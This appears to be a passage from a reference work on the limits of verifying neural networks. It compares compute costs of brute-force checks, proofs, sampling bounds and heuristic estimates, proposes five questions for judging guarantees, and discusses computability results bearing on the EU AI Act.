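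An idle guarantee can still be true and meaningful, and it can stop being idle when the agent buys a bigger computer. *The Undeclared Posit of Potential Infinity* (2026) calls the assumption that one can always go one step further idle in a stronger sense, because no bigger computer would help. It argues that any record an agent could have mentions only finitely many objects, so a large enough finite universe would contain the same record. The paper also asks whether an agent could certify a claim, which is a stricter requirement than the one here. Three thousand tests without a failure don't certify that a model's failure rate is low, but at least one would almost certainly have failed if the model failed on one input in 100.

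### How far away is each rung?

The table below compares computations that people have done with some they haven't. The first column of years assumes a fixed budget and that a dollar buys twice as many operations every two years, which is close to the long-run trend for AI chips. The second assumes fivefold growth each year, the rate that Epoch AI, a research institute, gives for the computation used to train leading language models since 2020. That rate reflects larger budgets as well as better chips.

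| Computation | Operations | Years away, fixed budget | Years away, fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running all 151 toy networks of Gross and colleagues on every input | 2 × 10^16 | done | done |
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10^26 | done | done |
| 2^128 operations, one for each possible 128-bit encryption key | 3 × 10^38 | 79 | 17 |
| Everything the observable universe could have computed so far | 10^120 | 620 | 133 |
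| Running a language model on every 1,000-token input | 10^5015 | 33,000 | 7,100 |

The figure for the largest training run is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, as of September 2026. A forum post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, puts a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27. Starting from that number, a fixed budget would reach the later rungs less than three years sooner.

The figure for the universe comes from the physicist Seth Lloyd. Quantum mechanics limits how many operations a system can perform each second, in proportion to its energy E. The limit is 2E/πħ, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applies this to all the matter close enough for light from it to have reached us. If ρ is the density of that matter, c the speed of light and t the age of the universe, the energy is roughly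 ρc² × (ct)³. Dividing by ħ and multiplying by t gives

number of operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10^120.

Lloyd counts changes to single bits, and an ordinary arithmetic operation requires many such changes. The difference matters little on this scale, because a factor of 1,000 moves a rung by only 20 years at a fixed budget.

The years in the last two rows assume that the trends continue, which they can't. By Lloyd's formula for speed, a computer with the mass of the Earth could perform about 10^83 operations a year, and the fixed-budget trend would pass that in under 400 years. Lloyd's total grows with the square of the universe's age, so waiting another 14 billion years or so would only multiply it by four.

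### Five questions to ask of a guarantee

The following test is this reference's own proposal. It asks five questions about any guarantee:

1. What exactly is the claim?
2. Which inputs does it cover?
3. How much computation does it take at the network's actual size, with a method somebody has?
4. Who can check it?
5. What does it assume?

The table applies these questions to five guarantees from earlier sections.

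| Claim | Inputs covered | Cost at actual size | Who can check it | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force checkability: running a language model on every input would reveal any failure | All 10^5000 inputs of 1,000 tokens | 10^5015 operations | Nobody | Unlimited time and memory, and a way to recognise failures |
| NP-hardness: no polynomial-time method finds the smallest sufficient circuit in every network | One input or a given list, but all possible networks | No figure for any particular network | Anyone who can follow the proof | P ≠ NP |
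| Compact proof: a toy network's average accuracy is at least about 0.95 | All 16.8 million | 2^25, or 34 million operations | Anyone with the weights and a laptop | The general argument and the program are correct |
| Sampling bound: a language model fails on at most one input in 1,000, with 95% confidence | Inputs drawn like the test inputs | 3,000 runs, or 6 × 10^18 operations | Anyone who can run the model and recognise a failure | Independent tests, and a model that behaves the same in use |
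| Heuristic estimate: an untrained network gives a certain output about twice in a million inputs | Random inputs from a stated distribution | About as much as 5,695 runs | Anyone with the weights can repeat it, and millions of runs would test it | The connections it ignores don't matter |

The brute-force guarantee is idle for everyone, but the compact proof and the sampling bound are informative for anyone who can do the checks in the table.

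Whether the NP-hardness result is useful or idle depends on who is using it. If a company advertises a program that quickly finds the smallest circuit in any network, a buyer who knows the result has good reason to doubt the advertisement. A team that wants the smallest circuit in one particular network learns much less from the result, because the team's search could succeed or fail whether or not the result is true.

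A heuristic estimate can be partly idle. In ARC's example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, a laboratory can check how often each condition occurs. After 250 billion runs without a catastrophe, it could also conclude that the probability of one is below about 10^-11. But no test it could do would distinguish the estimated probability of 10^-18 from 10^-14, so it has to take the last seven orders of magnitude on trust unless someone finds a better argument.

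### Costs fall

A judgement that a guarantee is idle should be dated, because a guarantee nobody can use today may be usable in ten years as computing power grows. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

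The falling price of performance is less relevant than it looks, because people can often get the same performance for less money only by switching to a different model, and that doesn't reduce the work of checking the old one.

Faster computers also help little when the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the input. The computation in the largest known training run would be enough to run a network like those of Gross and colleagues on every list of ten numbers, but not on every list of eleven. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, it takes about 12 years to be able to add one more number on the same budget. For a language model with a trillion weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same computation would be enough for every input of two tokens but not every input of three, and each additional token would take about 33 years.

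### Someone may find a shortcut

A better objection is that the amount of computation the obvious method takes may be unrelated to the amount needed to find the answer. Kornai's number D and the cubic proof of Gross and colleagues are both examples.

This is why the third question is about a method somebody has. The ladder shows that nobody will ever run every input of 1,000 tokens, but someone may still prove something about all of them. Any such shortcut would be a new guarantee with its own resource requirements and assumptions, and the old guarantee would contribute nothing to it. For example, knowing that a finite search would settle whether D is prime doesn't help anyone find the short proof that it isn't.

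Something can be determined even if nobody can calculate it. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* comes close to overlooking this. It uses Lloyd's bound to argue that if processing 10^120 bits wouldn't be enough to predict a system's behaviour, a new law about the whole system wouldn't conflict with the physics of its parts. Whatever its merits for biology, this argument doesn't carry over to networks. The weights fix the output for every input, including the ones nobody will ever run, and anyone who has them can test a proposed law about the network's behaviour on any input by running the network once.

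### In-principle claims can guide research

Researchers might say they need in-principle claims to justify starting work at all, and to answer people who think networks defy explanation. This argument has some merit. If someone believes that no account of a network's behaviour could exist, researchers can fairly reply that the network is a finite calculation and that every step of it is available.

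Serious critics rarely believe that, however. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. A finite calculation can easily lack a simple description, so the in-principle claim doesn't answer this worry. Researchers also can't learn much about the claim from their results, because a failed project would look the same whether no explanation existed or one existed but was a trillion pages long.

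Conjectures that address how much computation is needed are much better guides for research. For instance, ARC's matching sampling principle sets a standard that researchers can try to meet on a particular type of network, and they can tell when they have failed. The results for the deeper networks in the 2026 contest gave researchers a reason to look for better estimators for networks of that shape.

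In-principle claims are more useful when they are negative. If no procedure could complete a task even with unlimited time, a laboratory shouldn't attempt that exact task. It still has to check whether the impossible task is the one it faces.

### The line is vague

There is no exact number of operations at which a computation becomes infeasible, and Wang's paradox shows how much trouble a vague limit can cause. Dummett's discussion of the paradox suggests a way to reason with such a limit. A vague word has a range of acceptable "sharpenings", which make it exact while keeping all the clear cases. Something on the border between orange and red is neither definitely orange nor definitely red, but "it is either orange or red" is definitely true because it holds wherever we draw the line. Similarly, we can put the limit of feasibility for today's laboratories at 10^27 or 10^30 operations. With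 either limit, running the toy networks on every input is feasible and performing 10^5015 operations is not.

For a particular decision, the agent's budget usually replaces the vague limit. For example, an auditor with $10,000 and a week can work out whether a check fits that budget.

Dubucs and Marion would object to building a budget into the definition. They want the rules for when we may assert a statement to avoid explicit mention of human capacities, as ordinary definitions of truth do. That may be a reasonable demand for a theory of meaning, but people deciding whether to rely on a network need to know what they themselves can check, so a definition that left out their capacities would defeat its purpose.

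### Computability and the law

Lawmakers have begun to demand guarantees about AI, including transparency and a right to explanation. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act* that some of these demands may be impossible to meet on any digital computer. They take trustworthiness to mean guaranteed correct results, and ask what a computer with unlimited time and memory could guarantee.

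Their first result concerns classification. Suppose a bank should approve every applicant whose score, which can be any real number, is at least 0.5. A computer can't read infinitely many digits, so it works from better and better approximations. If the true score is exactly 0.5, every approximation may be 0.5 as well. To approve the applicant, the computer has to stop at some point, say when its approximation is within a billionth of the true score. But a score one ten-billionth below 0.5, which should be rejected, could have produced the same approximations up to then. If the computer never stops, the applicant with exactly 0.5 never gets an answer. The same problem arises for any task in which two classes touch, meaning that some inputs in one class are arbitrarily close to inputs in the other.

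The second result, about training, is that no algorithm can recover every network with real-valued weights from a fixed number of examples of its behaviour, however well someone chooses the examples. This holds even if the algorithm only has to find a network that computes the same function.

*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can reliably predict when an approximate solution to one of these uncomputable problems will be wrong. A system therefore cannot be relied on to recognise when it is about to fail on such a problem and ask a person for help. The paper also finds that the limit on training can be partly avoided by not requiring the learned network to be exactly right.

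The first two limits disappear if all numbers have a fixed number of decimal places, as they do in much practical computing. For classification with a bounded range of inputs, this is because there are finitely many possible inputs, so a program could store the right answer for each. This guarantee is idle because even greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades have about 10^1888 possible versions, and nobody could store a table that long. Also, if the original task is uncomputable, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the rounded version gives the same answer.

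These theorems are correct about the idealised setting, but their use to a regulator is less clear. Boche and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on how one describes the task, and that their notion of trustworthiness is rather strict. The step from classification to a right to explanation also seems doubtful. An applicant rejected by a bank wants to know why the bank's computer made that decision. The computer used finitely many digits, and the bank can examine the calculation it performed, even if no computer could classify every real-valued score correctly.

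A small change in the legal requirement can also remove the obstacle for classification. The law might require a correct answer only when the score is at least 0.001 away from 0.5, and allow either answer when it is closer. The two classes would then no longer touch, so a bank that measured every score to within 0.0005 could comply.
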